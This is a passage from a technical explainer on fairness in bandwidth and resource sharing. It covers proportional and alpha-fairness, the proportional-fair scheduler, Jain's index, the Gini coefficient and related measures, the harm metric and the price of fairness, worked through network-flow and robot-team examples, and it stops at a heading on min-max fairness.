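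In the three-flow network, let every budget be 1. The two links carry equal traffic, so they have the same price, μ. The long flow pays 2μ per unit and settles at a rate of 1/(2μ), while each short flow settles at 1/μ. The rates on a link must add up to 1, so μ = 1.5, the long flow's rate is ⅓, and each short flow's rate is ⅔. If all three flows started at ½ with these prices, the long flow would pay 1.5 and slow down, while each short flow would pay 0.75 and speed up. At the final rates every flow pays 1, but the long flow's payment covers two links, so it gets half the rate of a short flow.

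The resulting allocation x passes Kelly's test. With budgets of 1, dividing by x is the same as multiplying by λ, so the sum of percentage changes equals the total cost of y minus the total cost of x at the current prices. If only full links have a nonzero price, no feasible y can put more traffic on those links than x does, so y can't cost more than x and the sum is zero or less.

When links signal congestion before they are full, the resulting rates only approximate proportional fairness. Kelly shows that the rates converge from any starting point if the signals arrive instantly. If the signals are delayed and reactions to them are fast, the rates can oscillate.

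Budgets also let users express how much capacity is worth to them. If each user picks the budget that maximises its own utility minus its bill, the network maximises total utility minus the cost of congestion. This holds only when users treat prices as given. A large user that anticipates its own effect on the price will bid less, and the loss in total utility is then provably at most 25%. Assuming that users treat prices as given is harmless with millions of flows, but probably not with three drone operators over one city.

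Mo and Walrand removed the need for links to signal anything. In their scheme, a link's price is the time packets wait in its queue, and each sender adjusts its window to keep a fixed number of its own packets queued in the network. In a simulation of five connections with different propagation delays sharing one bottleneck, their method delivered between 3,479 and 4,373 packets per connection, while TCP Reno, a widely used version of the internet's standard congestion control, delivered between 2,159 and 6,723. However, each sender must know how long its packets would take if the queues were empty, and it can only estimate this.

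### The alpha-fair family

In the same paper, Mo and Walrand changed Kelly's inequality by raising each denominator to a power α:

(y₁ − x₁)/x₁^α + … + (yₙ − xₙ)/xₙ^α ≤ 0.

On a convex set, an allocation meets this condition exactly when it maximises the sum of the utilities

U(x) = x^(1−α)/(1−α), with U(x) = log x when α = 1.

U is log x at α = 1 because the slope of U is 1/x^α for every α, and log x has slope 1/x. Because of this slope, if one participant has half as much as another, a small extra amount is worth 2^α times as much to the one with less. That factor is 1 when α = 0, 2 when α = 1, 4 when α = 2 and 1,024 when α = 10. As α grows, gains to the smallest share outweigh gains to all the others.

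The three-flow network makes the whole family visible. If the long flow gets x, each short flow gets the rest of its link, 1 − x. Raising x by a small amount adds 1/x^α to the total utility for each unit moved and takes away 2/(1 − x)^α, because two short flows each lose a unit. At the optimum, these are equal:

1/x^α = 2/(1 − x)^α, so (1 − x)/x = 2^(1/α), and x = 1/(1 + 2^(1/α)).

| α | What the rule does | Long flow | Each short flow |
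|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as a limit) | Maximises the total rate | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Proportional fairness | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | Minimises potential delay | 0.414 | 0.586 |
| ∞ (as a limit) | Max-min fairness | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The total rate falls from 2 to 1.5 on the way down the table.

*Bandwidth sharing* (Massoulié and Roberts, 2002) introduced the criterion at α = 2. Its utility is −1/x, and 1/x is the time a flow needs to send one unit of data at rate x. Maximising the sum of utilities therefore minimises the total transfer time, if the rates stay fixed until the transfers finish. In the three-flow network, when each flow sends one unit, the transfer times add up to 6 under max-min fairness (2 + 2 + 2), 6 under proportional fairness (3 + 1.5 + 1.5) and about 5.83 at α = 2.

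The internet came to share capacity in roughly this way, although nobody designed it to. *Control of communication networks* (2008) describes TCP Reno as implicitly maximising a utility of the form −1/(T²x), where T is the round-trip time, the time a packet takes to reach its destination plus the time its acknowledgement takes to return. This places TCP Reno at α = 2, with a weight of 1/T². At the same rate of packet loss, a flow with twice the round-trip time gets half the rate. Kelly points out that this bias can distort where companies build. A nearby copy of popular content that users reach over two congested links can deliver more data than a distant copy behind one congested link and a long empty one, if the long link takes about two and a half times as long to cross as a short one. This can happen even though the nearby copy uses twice as much scarce capacity.

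Mo and Walrand prove that the alpha-fair rates approach the max-min rates as α grows, but no finite α reaches them in the three-flow network. The long flow gets 0.483 at α = 10, and α must be about 35 for it to get within 1% of its max-min rate of ½.

### When the choice of alpha matters

On a single shared link, α makes no difference, because every positive value gives equal shares. The choice begins to matter only when there are several bottlenecks, and how much it matters depends on the network. Virtamo, in *Fairness*, a set of lecture slides, works out the long flow's share for a row of links with capacity 1, where n₀ long flows cross all the links and link j also carries nⱼ short flows. The four cases fit one formula:

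x₀ = 1/(n₀ + (n₁^α + n₂^α + …)^(1/α)).

With ten links and one short flow on each, a single long flow gets 0.09 under proportional fairness, 0.24 at α = 2 and 0.5 under max-min fairness. In Le Boudec's network of two 10 Mb/s links, with one short flow on the first and nine on the second, the long flow gets 0.91 Mb/s under proportional fairness and 1 Mb/s under max-min fairness. The choice of α matters little in that network because the second link is so much more crowded than the first that it determines the long flow's rate almost by itself.

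For a fixed set of flows, proportional fairness gives the long flow a lower rate than max-min fairness does, but achieves a higher total rate. This trade-off looks worse when flows come and go, as Massoulié and Roberts (2000) found in *Bandwidth sharing and admission control for elastic traffic*. They modelled a row of links on which transfers start at random times and leave when they finish. A long transfer with a low rate stays in the network longer, so long transfers accumulate. The average number in progress grows in proportion to the number of links under proportional fairness, but they estimate that it grows only with the logarithm of that number under max-min fairness. They conclude that max-min fairness is preferable in this network under random traffic, and proportional fairness when the flows are fixed.

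Verloop, Borst and Núñez Queija (2006) compared alpha-fair sharing with the policies that minimise average delay in similar networks. The best policy was only modestly better than alpha-fair sharing with a fixed α, as long as α was not too small. A designer who expects tasks to keep arriving therefore has some reason to set α to 2 or more rather than 1, but little reason to tune it precisely.

Raising α above 1 removes some of proportional fairness's convenient properties. The allocation again depends on the units in which each participant measures its benefit, and the effect of a weight changes. On a single link, a flow with twice the weight of another gets twice the rate at α = 1, but at α = 2 it needs four times the weight to get twice the rate.

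### The proportional-fair scheduler

A cellular base station that serves one phone at a time has to choose a phone for each time slot instead of giving each one a steady fraction of the channel. The rate at which it can send data to each phone changes from moment to moment. Always choosing the phone with the highest rate would starve those with weak signals. Qualcomm's solution is to serve the phone with the highest R/T, where R is the phone's currently possible rate and T is its average throughput so far. *Convergence of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms* links this rule to Kelly's criterion.

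The rule follows from maximising the sum of logarithms. After each slot, the station updates every average as T ← (1 − 1/c)T + (1/c)r, where r is the rate the phone received (zero if the station served another phone) and c is the averaging window in slots. The update lowers every phone's log T by about 1/c. Serving a phone adds about R/(cT) to its log T, so serving the phone with the highest R/T adds the most to the sum. *Asymptotic Properties of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms* (2003) proves that, with stationary channels and a very long window, the averages settle at the point that maximises the sum of logarithms.

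Suppose phone A can receive either 2,000 or 1,000 kb/s and phone B either 200 or 100 kb/s. Each phone's speed changes randomly and independently, and its two speeds are equally likely. Taking turns gives A an average of 750 kb/s and B 75 kb/s. The proportional-fair rule serves whichever phone is at its higher speed when the other isn't, and divides the remaining slots evenly. A then gets 875 kb/s and B 87.5 kb/s, both about 17% more than with taking turns. Always serving the faster phone would give A 1,500 kb/s and B nothing.

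Viswanath, Tse and Laroia (2002), in *Opportunistic Beamforming Using Dumb Antennas*, explain that this gain depends on how strongly the signals fluctuate. For phones whose signals barely change, they propose using several transmit antennas to create fluctuations. A long averaging window lets the station wait for a better peak, but a phone in a bad spot may wait a long time for its turn.

When rates don't fluctuate, the rule divides time equally. At the charging dock from the previous section, each of the five robots would get a fifth of the dock's time, and the one with the old battery would receive a tenth as much charge as each of the others.

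## What do Jain's index and other variance-based measures tell us?

Even if the schedule divides the dock's time equally, some robots may arrive late and others may stay too long, so an operator needs a score to measure how evenly the robots actually shared the time. Most of the scores engineers use for this, including Jain's index, are based on the variance of the robots' shares.

Suppose four robots share a dock for 12 hours a day. They charge for 1, 2, 4 and 5 hours on Monday and for 2, 2, 2 and 6 hours on Tuesday, so the mean is 3 hours on both days. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which for Monday is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. Its square root is the standard deviation, 1.58 hours, and dividing that by the mean gives the coefficient of variation (CV), 0.53. Jain's index is the square of the total divided by n times the sum of squares, where n is the number of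 robots. For Monday it is 144/(4 × 46) = 0.78.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, compares every share with every other share instead of with the mean. It adds up the differences between all pairs, counting each pair twice, and divides the sum by 2n times the total. Monday's differences add up to 28, so the coefficient is 28/96 = 0.29. The max-to-mean ratio is the largest share divided by the average.

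| Measure | Calculation | Monday (1, 2, 4, 5) | Tuesday (2, 2, 2, 6) | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | average of (x − mean)² | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| CV | standard deviation / mean | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Jain's index | (sum of x)² / (n × sum of x²) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1/CV | mean / standard deviation | 1.90 | 1.73 | no finite value |
| Gini coefficient | sum of differences / (2n × sum of x) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0 |
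| Max-to-mean ratio | largest x / mean | 1.67 | 2 | 1 |

As *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) points out, the Gini coefficient runs in the opposite direction from Jain's index, with 0 for perfect equality. Monday was fairer by Jain's index, but Tuesday was fairer by the Gini coefficient. Jain's index squares the shares, which gives Tuesday's single 6-hour share a lot of influence, while the Gini coefficient uses the differences between shares without squaring them.

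### How to read Jain's index

Jain, Chiu and Hawe wanted an index that worked for any number of users, didn't depend on the unit of measurement, stayed between 0 and 1, and responded to every change in the shares. Variance depends on the unit, since measuring payments in cents instead of dollars multiplies it by 10,000. The CV has no fixed upper limit, and they asked how to interpret a CV of 359. (The maximum for n users is √(n − 1), so a CV that high requires almost 129,000 users.) The ratio of the smallest share to the largest meets the first three requirements but not the fourth, because it is 1/5 for both (1, 3, 5) and (1, 4, 5). They called the fourth property continuity, although sensitivity would be a better word.

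If k of n users get the same amount a and the rest get nothing, their index is (ka)²/(n × ka²) = k/n, the fraction of users who get anything. In their example, ten of 100 people get $2 each and the rest get nothing, so the index is 0.1, while the squared CV is 9. They squared the shares to get this simple reading. Replacing the squares with some other power r still gives an index between 0 and 1, but its value in this case is (k/n)^(r−1), which equals k/n only when r = 2.

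For less extreme allocations, n times the index gives an effective number of participants. Monday's index of 0.78 means the four robots shared the dock about as evenly as if 3.1 of them had split it equally.

The lowest possible score on Jain's index for n users is 1/n, when one user takes everything. Two robots therefore can't score below 0.5, while twenty can score as low as 0.05, so comparing teams of different sizes is risky. Chance makes the comparison even less reliable. *The Optimization Trilemma* proves that when shares are drawn at random from one distribution, the index approaches the squared mean divided by the mean of the squares as the team grows. For the exponential distribution that limit is 0.5, but four robots whose shares come from the same distribution score at least 0.62 on average, even though their planning is no better.

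The index can also be high when shares differ widely. Jain, Chiu and Hawe prove that if the largest share is at most K times the smallest, the index is at least 4K/(K + 1)². In IBM's SNA network, the largest permitted window was three times the smallest, so the index was at least 0.75. Tuesday's shares also have a ratio of 3, and their index is exactly 0.75. For K = 2 the minimum is 0.89, which is the score of a team where one robot in three gets twice as much as each of the others.

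### Jain's index, CV and 1/CV are one measure

The mean of the squares equals the squared mean plus the variance. Dividing the top and bottom of Jain's index by n² therefore gives

J = mean²/(mean² + variance) = 1/(1 + CV²).

The formula holds when the variance is the sum of squared deviations divided by n. Some software divides by n − 1 instead, which would give 0.73 rather than 0.78 for Monday.

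Aloor and colleagues score their simulated vehicles by 1/CV. Rearranging the formula gives CV² = (1 − J)/J, so

1/CV = √(J/(1 − J)).

Jain's index J and 1/CV, the inverse of the coefficient of variation, always rank a pair of allocations in the same order, but 1/CV has no upper bound and magnifies differences near equality. When J rises from 0.50 to 0.51, 1/CV rises from 1.00 to 1.02. When J rises from 0.98 to 0.99, 1/CV rises from 7 to 9.95.

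The choice between J and 1/CV matters when researchers average over several runs. Suppose one planner scores J = 0.50 and 0.99 in two runs, and another scores 0.80 and 0.90. The second planner has the higher average J (0.85 against 0.75), but the first has the higher average 1/CV (5.5 against 2.5), almost entirely because of its 0.99 run. Anyone comparing published results should check which score was averaged.

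Reporting Jain's index together with the CV adds nothing, because each determines the other. *TDMA-Based Communications—Control Co-Design for Cooperative Carrying* (Seifaei, Lübke and colleagues, 2026) reports both, along with the Gini coefficient, as complementary metrics. It simulates four robots that carry a load together while one of them, the leader, broadcasts the load's position. With a fixed leader, Jain's index for airtime is 0.25 and the Gini coefficient is 0.75. When the leader changes every ten seconds, the values are 0.91 and 0.16. An index of 0.91 implies a CV of 0.31, but the Gini coefficient of 0.16 is new information. The fixed leader's Gini coefficient adds nothing, because when k of n users share equally and the rest get nothing, Jain's index is always k/n and the Gini coefficient is always 1 − k/n. The paper's introduction gives the fixed leader's index as 0.33, which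 must be a slip, since one leader among four robots gives 0.25.

Seifaei and colleagues also tried larger teams with a changing leader. The index was 0.85 for eight robots and 0.46 for twelve. These values correspond to 6.8 and 5.5 effective robots, so the larger team spread its airtime over fewer robots. They attribute this to choosing leaders at random, because a 200-second run has only 20 turns, and they expect that a fixed rotation would keep the shares even.

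### What the scores leave out

All of these scores are perfect whether four robots get one hour each or three hours each. A larger total can also make the score worse. Jain, Chiu and Hawe show that a small increase in one user's share raises the index only if that share is below the sum of the squared shares divided by the sum of the shares. On Monday this threshold was 46/12 = 3.83 hours. If the robot with 5 hours had stayed for a sixth while the dock was otherwise idle, no robot would have lost time, but the index would have fallen from 0.78 to 0.74.

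This is why maximising the index wasted capacity in the two-flow network. *How to measure efficiency?* (2007) also criticises this flaw. Researchers usually find the allocation by optimising an objective and calculate the index afterwards, as *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) does.

Variance-based scores are also a poor guide to the worst-off participant's share, because they count a share one hour below the mean the same as a share one hour above it. The worst-off robot got 1 hour on Monday and 2 hours on Tuesday, so Tuesday is fairer by the max-min criterion, but Monday has the higher Jain's index. An operator worried about a flat battery should look at the smallest share directly.

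The scores also do not depend on which robot got which share. The daily index is 0.78 whether each robot keeps its Monday share every day or the four robots rotate through the four shares. Over four days of rotation each robot gets 12 hours, so an index calculated on the four-day totals would be 1 with rotation and 0.78 with fixed shares.

Finally, the index is suitable only for quantities with a meaningful zero. Adding the same amount to every share raises the score unless the shares are already equal. Two robots that finish after 10 and 20 minutes score 0.90, but if the clock starts an hour earlier, their times are 70 and 80 minutes and they score 0.996. For the same reason, when the shares measure time or energy spent, wasting more of it can raise the score.

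### An axiomatic theory of fairness measures

With so many candidates, one can ask which measures follow from a few basic requirements. Lan, Kao and colleagues (2010), in *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation*, propose five:

- Small changes in the shares cause only small changes in the measure.
- Multiplying every share by the same number changes nothing.
- When shares are equal, adding one more user matters less and less, in proportion, as the number of users grows.
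- An engineer can calculate the measure in stages, first within two groups of users and then between the groups, and the result doesn't depend on how the users are grouped.
- With two users, equal shares are fairer than giving everything to one.

If p₁, …, pₙ are the users' fractions of the total, power functions then lead to a family with one parameter, β:

f(p) = ±(p₁^(1−β) + … + pₙ^(1−β))^(1/β),

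with a plus sign for β below 1 and a minus sign above it, so that a larger value always means fairer. At β = −1 the formula becomes 1/(p₁² + … + pₙ²), which is n times Jain's index, the effective number of participants again. As β approaches 0, it becomes a function of entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. The Gini coefficient isn't in the family, because it can't generally be calculated in stages.

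The parameter β sets how much weight the smallest shares get. Monday scores higher at β = −1 (3.13 to Tuesday's 3.00), but Tuesday scores higher near β = 0 (3.46 to 3.44) and at β = 2 (−4.47 to −4.84). Which day counts as fairer therefore depends on how much a short share matters, and no calculation can settle that.

For positive β, the family is closely related to alpha-fairness. If T is the total and α = β, the sum of the alpha-fair utilities is

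T^(1−α) × |f|^α/(1 − α).

The alpha-fair objective combines a part that depends only on the total with a part that depends only on how evenly the participants divide it. At α = 2, Monday's allocation of 1, 2, 4 and 5 gives −(4.84)²/12 = −1.95, where 12 is the total and 4.84 depends only on the shares. This equals the usual sum, −(1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅕). Lan and colleagues prove that this combination gives fairness the most weight it can have before the planner would sometimes reject a change that helped one participant and hurt nobody. Maximising Jain's index has this fault. Jain's index corresponds to α = −1, where the utility would be x²/2 and the objective would reward inequality, so no sensible alpha-fair objective contains it.

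Under every measure in the family, moving a little from a larger share to a smaller one never makes the allocation less fair. Mathematicians call this property Schur-concavity, and economists call it the Pigou–Dalton principle. The Gini coefficient has it too. The property provides a simple test of whether the choice of measure matters. The test sorts each allocation's shares from smallest to largest and compares the running totals as fractions of the overall total, which form the Lorenz curve when plotted. If one allocation's running totals are never lower than the other's, no measure with the property ranks it as less fair. In hours, Monday's running totals are 1, 3, 7 and 12, and Tuesday's are 2, 4, 6 and 12. Tuesday's are higher at the first two places and lower at the third, so different measures can rank the two days differently.

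Two fairness measures can rank allocations in the same order but differ greatly on how much fairer one is than another. In the encyclopedia article *Fairness* (2019), Tian Lan compares the allocations (1, 2, 3) and (1, 10, 100). Dividing the smallest share by the largest gives 0.33 and 0.01, so the first allocation looks 33 times as fair. Jain's index gives 0.86 and 0.41, so it looks about twice as fair. A claim that a new planner is "40% fairer" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

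### Harm instead of fairness

In *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index*, Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019) object to using the index to decide whether a company may release a new congestion control algorithm (the software that sets a sender's rate) onto the internet. Suppose a sender with an old algorithm and a sender with a new one share a 100 Mb/s link. Jain's index is 0.61 whether the old one gets 90 Mb/s and the new one 10, or the reverse. But people who never chose the new algorithm lose out only when the new one gets 90.

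They have two further objections. Perfect fairness is too strict a standard in practice, since even flows that all use Cubic, the default algorithm in Linux, don't share fairly with each other. Designers therefore argue that a little unfairness is acceptable, but nobody has agreed on how much. Fairness also makes sense for things that users divide, such as throughput, but not for things that everyone wants to be low, such as delay.

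Their alternative, harm, compares a flow's performance alone, x, with its performance beside a competitor, y. Harm is (x − y)/x for metrics where higher is better, such as throughput, and (y − x)/y for metrics where lower is better, such as delay, so 0 is harmless and 1 is the maximum. In their example, Alice's video call runs at 15 Mb/s with 40 ms of delay until a roommate starts a large download. Throughput then falls to 10 Mb/s, a harm of 0.33, and delay rises to 50 ms, a harm of 0.2.

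Harm also accounts for demand, so a flow that can never use more than 10% of a link suffers no harm when another takes the other 90%. Jain's index can do the same if the engineer follows the 1984 advice and measures each share as a fraction of demand. The shares are then 1 and 0.9, and the index is 0.997. No choice of metric fixes the first objection, because the index is the same whichever user is ahead.

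Ware and colleagues derive three possible thresholds from the basic rule that a new algorithm may do no more harm to old flows than old flows do to each other. For example, under the old algorithm a long transfer might take 75% of a link and a short one 25%.

- **Equivalent harm** allows a new short flow to take only the 25% that an old short flow would take. They reject this as too strict, because it preserves the old algorithm's faults.
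- **Worst-case harm** allows as much damage as any old traffic causes. They reject it as too loose, because one rare, destructive kind of traffic would excuse every new algorithm.
- **Symmetric harm** allows the new short flow to take up to 75%, because the long flow does that much harm to short ones. They prefer this threshold but don't regard it as final.

Islam, Hiorth and colleagues (2022), in *Is It Really Necessary to Go Beyond A Fairness Metric*, replied that nobody had tested the practical benefits of the harm metric and that it needs more experimental data than Jain's index. Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, have since reduced the number of experiments needed. Their search tool uses a genetic algorithm to find the network settings where algorithms interact worst. With 300 experiments, it found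 harm about as high as a sweep of 3,500 did.

Harm would be easy to calculate for drones, since planners such as FiReFly already compute each robot's solo cost. But it limits only what a newcomer does to established users, not what they do to the newcomer. That is reasonable on the internet, where a sender who does badly with a new algorithm can go back to the old one. A small drone operator entering a crowded airspace has no such option, and Kurtz and Abbas expect such operators to stay away.

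## How much total performance does each criterion give up?

A rule that protects badly placed participants can lower the total that the system delivers. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis proposed a standard measure of this loss in *The Price of Fairness* (2011):

price of fairness = (highest possible total − total under the fair allocation) / highest possible total.

In the two-flow network from the first section, the fair allocation (5, 3) gives up no total performance because it already fills the shared link. In the three-flow network, where a long flow crosses two links that each carry a short flow, the highest total is 2. Proportional fairness reaches 1.67, which is 17% less than the highest total, and max-min fairness reaches 1.5, which is 25% less.

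Air traffic scheduling was the practical motivation for the measure. Delays cost US passenger airlines an estimated $10 billion in the year to September 2008. Researchers had published many methods for scheduling flights at a lower total cost, but most remained unused. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute this to concerns about fairness, because some airlines would have been worse off. Airlines save nothing from a schedule they refuse to adopt, so a fair schedule with a somewhat higher total cost can be better in practice.

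### Worst-case bounds

Their analysis assumes a central planner who knows everyone's utility, and a convex and compact feasible set. The main result also assumes that every participant would reach the same maximum utility if the planner favoured it alone. With n participants, the price of fairness is then at most

- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness

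For every number of participants n, some feasible set has a loss equal to the max-min bound. The proportional bound is exact in this sense only when n is a perfect square. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) gives a formula for the exact proportional bound at every n, which is noticeably lower than the earlier bound for two participants and almost the same for ten.

| Participants | Proportional, 2011 bound | Proportional, exact | Max-min, exact |
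|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81% | 81% | 96.1% |

The proportional bound follows from Kelly's condition. If x is the proportionally fair allocation, every feasible allocation y satisfies y₁/(nx₁) + … + yₙ/(nxₙ) ≤ 1, so participant j's utility has weight 1/(nxⱼ). Under this constraint, the total is highest when the participants with the smallest weights receive utility first, up to the maximum of 1 each. The loss is worst when √n participants have weight 1/√n and all the others have weight 1. The highest total is then √n, all of it going to the participants with the smaller weight. The fair allocation gives each of them 1/√n and each of the others 1/n, for a total of 2 − 1/√n.

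A network with 100 flows loses exactly this much. Ten links of capacity 1 stand in a row, each with its own short flow, and 90 long flows cross all ten. Shutting off the long flows gives the largest total, 10. Proportional fairness gives each short flow 0.1 and each long flow 0.01, for a total of 1.9, a loss of 81%. The long flows take 90% of every link, and each unit they carry displaces ten units of short traffic. Max-min fairness loses the same 81% with only nine long flows on these links, because it gives all 19 flows 0.1 each, again for a total of 1.9.

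### Unequal participants and indivisible resources

The bounds in the table do not hold when some participants could achieve much more than others. In the first section's example, two jobs that earn 2 and 1 per hour share one machine. Proportional fairness earns 1.5 per hour instead of 2, a loss of 25% even with only two participants. By the exact formula in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, 25% is the largest possible loss for two participants whose maximum utilities are 2 and 1.

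The loss in total performance grows as the gap between participants' rates widens. On the Wi-Fi channel with an 11 Mb/s and a 1 Mb/s station, the highest possible total is 11 Mb/s. Proportional fairness delivers 6 Mb/s, a loss of 45%. With two participants, the loss never exceeds 50%, because proportional fairness always gives each of n participants at least 1/n of its own maximum, so the total is at least 1/n of the highest possible one.

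Max-min fairness has no such floor when it compares rates directly. It delivers 1.83 Mb/s on the same channel, 83% below the maximum total, and the loss approaches 100% as the slow station gets slower. Bertsimas and colleagues avoid this by applying max-min fairness to each participant's share as a fraction of its own maximum. This gives the two stations equal time on the channel, as proportional fairness does. Their max-min bounds therefore may not hold for systems that compare rates directly.

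Without a convex feasible set, even two identical participants can lose almost all of their total utility. Suppose a planner can either give a resource to one participant, who gains 1, or split it, so that each gains 0.05. Max-min fairness selects the split, and so does maximising the product of utilities. The total is then 0.1 instead of 1, a loss of 90%. Tossing a coin for the whole resource would give each participant an expected gain of 0.5 and lose nothing, because lotteries make the feasible set convex. Teams that divide whole parcels also have a non-convex feasible set, so neither bound applies to them unless they randomise or take turns.

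### One long flow and many short ones

Most networks lose less than the bounds allow. We can see how much less by extending the three-flow network to L links of capacity 1, each with its own short flow. Each unit of the long flow's rate x₀ displaces one unit of short traffic on each of the L links, so the total rate is L − (L − 1)x₀.

- The highest total is L, with the long flow shut off.
- Proportional fairness gives the long flow 1/(L + 1), for a total of (L² + 1)/(L + 1).
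- Max-min fairness gives the long flow ½, for a total of (L + 1)/2.

For ten links, the maximum total is 10. Proportional fairness gives a total of 9.18, which is 8% lower, and max-min fairness gives 5.5, which is 45% lower.

As the row gets longer, the percentage loss falls under proportional fairness and rises under max-min fairness. Proportional fairness gives up (L − 1)/(L + 1) units, which is always less than one, so its loss falls to about 1% at 100 links. Max-min fairness gives half of every link to a single flow, and its loss approaches 50%. The worst-case bounds on the loss rise towards 100% for both criteria over the same range.

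The number of participants is therefore a poor predictor of the loss. The row of ten links and Le Boudec's network of two 10 Mb/s links both have eleven flows, but their losses differ.

| Eleven flows | Price of proportional fairness | Price of max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 48% | 69% |
| Ten links in a row | 8% | 45% |
| Le Boudec's two links | 4.5% | 5% |

In Le Boudec's network, the crowded second link holds the long flow to at most 1 Mb/s under either criterion, so that flow can't displace much other traffic. The original three-flow network, a popular teaching example, loses 17% and 25% of its total throughput under the two criteria, and these are exactly the largest possible losses for three participants.

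### Total and evenness side by side

The three-flow network also shows how much the lost throughput raises Jain's index.

| α | Long flow | Total | Price of fairness | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 1.667 | 17% | 0.926 |
| 2 | 0.414 | 1.586 | 21% | 0.977 |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 25% | 1 |

Proportional fairness appears to offer the best tradeoff between total performance and fairness as measured by Jain's index. Moving from α = 0 to α = 1 raises the index by 0.26 and lowers total performance by a third of a unit. Going on to max-min fairness raises the index by only 0.07 and lowers the total by another sixth of a unit.

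The long flow's owner would still see a substantial gain from moving from proportional to max-min fairness, which raises that flow's rate by half. The total in this network is 2 − x₀, so each extra 0.1 for the long flow lowers the total by 0.1, however much the flow already has. Returns appear to diminish only because the index hardly changes when shares are already close. A designer who stops at α = 1 because the index is already above 0.9 is judging, perhaps without noticing, how much the smallest share matters. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (2012) treats the choice of objective as a problem in its own right and works through a case in air traffic management.

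### When a fairer rule delivers more

In the table above, the total falls as α rises. Researchers long suspected that this was true of every network, since it held in all the published examples. Tang, Wang and Low found the first exception, described in *Counter-intuitive throughput behaviors in networks under end-to-end control*. Wang (2005) proves in *A Theoretical Study of Internet Congestion Control* that the total does fall as α rises when every link has its own short flow and there is only one long flow, or two that cross equally many links. The standard examples all had one of these forms.

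The exception has five links in a row, each with its own short flow, and two long flows that cross different numbers of links. Links 1 and 2 have capacity 10, and links 3 to 5 have capacity 1,000. Long flow A crosses links 1 and 2, and long flow B crosses links 2 to 5.

B's route is longer, but A's is more congested, because nearly all the congestion is on the slow links. Raising α favours flows on more congested routes, whatever their length. Moving from proportional to max-min fairness raises A's rate from 2.5 to 3.3 and lowers B's from 3.7 to 3.3. Each unit that B gives up lets the short flows on all three fast links speed up, which adds more to the total than A's gain takes away. The total rises from about 3,006.3 to 3,006.7.

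That is an increase of about 0.01%, so the example disproves the general rule but offers little extra capacity. The highest total here is 3,020, and both criteria come within half a percent of it. Wang did not know whether larger gains were possible in other networks, but proved that for any positive α, some network's total keeps rising as α increases beyond that value. Wang also suspected that exceptions may be common in practice, because real networks have many more flows than bottlenecks.

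Adding capacity can also lower the total under a fair rule. In another of Wang's networks, four links each carry a short flow. One long flow crosses the first two links, another crosses the last two, and both also cross a fifth link. If the four links have capacity 10 and the fifth has capacity 2, each long flow gets 1 and each short flow gets 9, for a total of 38. Raising the fifth link's capacity to 3 gives each long flow 1.5 and each short flow 8.5, for a total of 37. This happens under proportional fairness, max-min fairness and every criterion between them. The two slowest flows each gain 50%, but an operator who judged the upgrade by total throughput would conclude that it had failed. Raising all capacities by the same percentage always raises the total.

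### What to expect in a particular system

Evidence from other fields also points to losses well below the bounds. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* cites two studies of organ transplants. Dickerson and colleagues (2014) found a small price of fairness in the standard model of kidney exchange. Hasankhani and Khademi (2022) found that proportional fairness gave up less total performance than max-min fairness in a model of the US heart transplant system.

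The loss in total performance can also vary with conditions within a single system. In their simulations of wireless networks, Radunović and Le Boudec found that the max-min fair, proportionally fair and highest-total allocations are almost the same when batteries are very short-lived. When batteries last a long time, the allocations differ sharply, and maximising the total can leave every flow except the most efficient one with nothing.

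*The Optimization Trilemma* examines the trade-off for groups of 1,000 simulated participants, who each pick from a short list of plans, such as times to run household appliances or bike stations to use. The method minimises a weighted sum of the system's inefficiency (how unevenly the combined plans load it), the participants' average discomfort, and unfairness (the standard deviation of their discomfort). The experiments covered 5,151 combinations of weights on each of three data sets. The interesting combinations are those whose results lie on the Pareto frontier of the three measures.

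The frontiers differed between datasets. On the bike-sharing data, only 17 combinations were on the frontier, and most of their results were close together, so there was little to trade off. On the household energy data, the frontier results differed mainly in unfairness, which suggests planners could reduce it a good deal while losing little efficiency or comfort. Only the synthetic data showed a wide trade-off between unfairness and inefficiency. The paper gives no percentage losses, so its results can't be compared with the bounds.

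In the same experiments, inefficiency was orders of magnitude larger than the other two terms in the weighted sum, so it dominated under most settings, and the trade-off changed mainly at weights between 0.9 and 1. Giving efficiency and fairness a weight of 0.5 each would therefore not produce an even compromise.

If the feasible set is known, a planner can solve the problem twice, once for the highest total and once for the fair allocation, and compare the results, so it doesn't need a worst-case bound. The bounds are more useful to operators who must agree on a rule before they know which flights or deliveries customers will request. Two or three similar operators can decide from the bounds alone, because the bounds are low. With a hundred operators, the bounds allow almost any loss, and the operators would learn more from testing the rule on past traffic, especially on days when long routes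 crossed several congested areas.

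## What changes when the thing shared is a cost?

The criteria described so far are mostly used to divide something that participants want, such as bandwidth. A team of robots mostly divides work, so the numbers in an allocation are costs, such as kilometres driven, minutes in the air or energy used. Max-min fairness carries over to costs almost unchanged, but proportional fairness doesn't. Variance-based scores such as Jain's index can favour plans in which every robot drives farther than it needs to.

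Suppose two robots share a set of deliveries, and the planner has found two ways to divide them. The robots drive 1 km and 8 km under plan P, and 5 km and 6 km under plan Q. P has the shorter total, 9 km against 11 km, but Q is more even. Both are Pareto efficient, since switching from either plan to the other makes one robot drive farther.

### Min-max fairness

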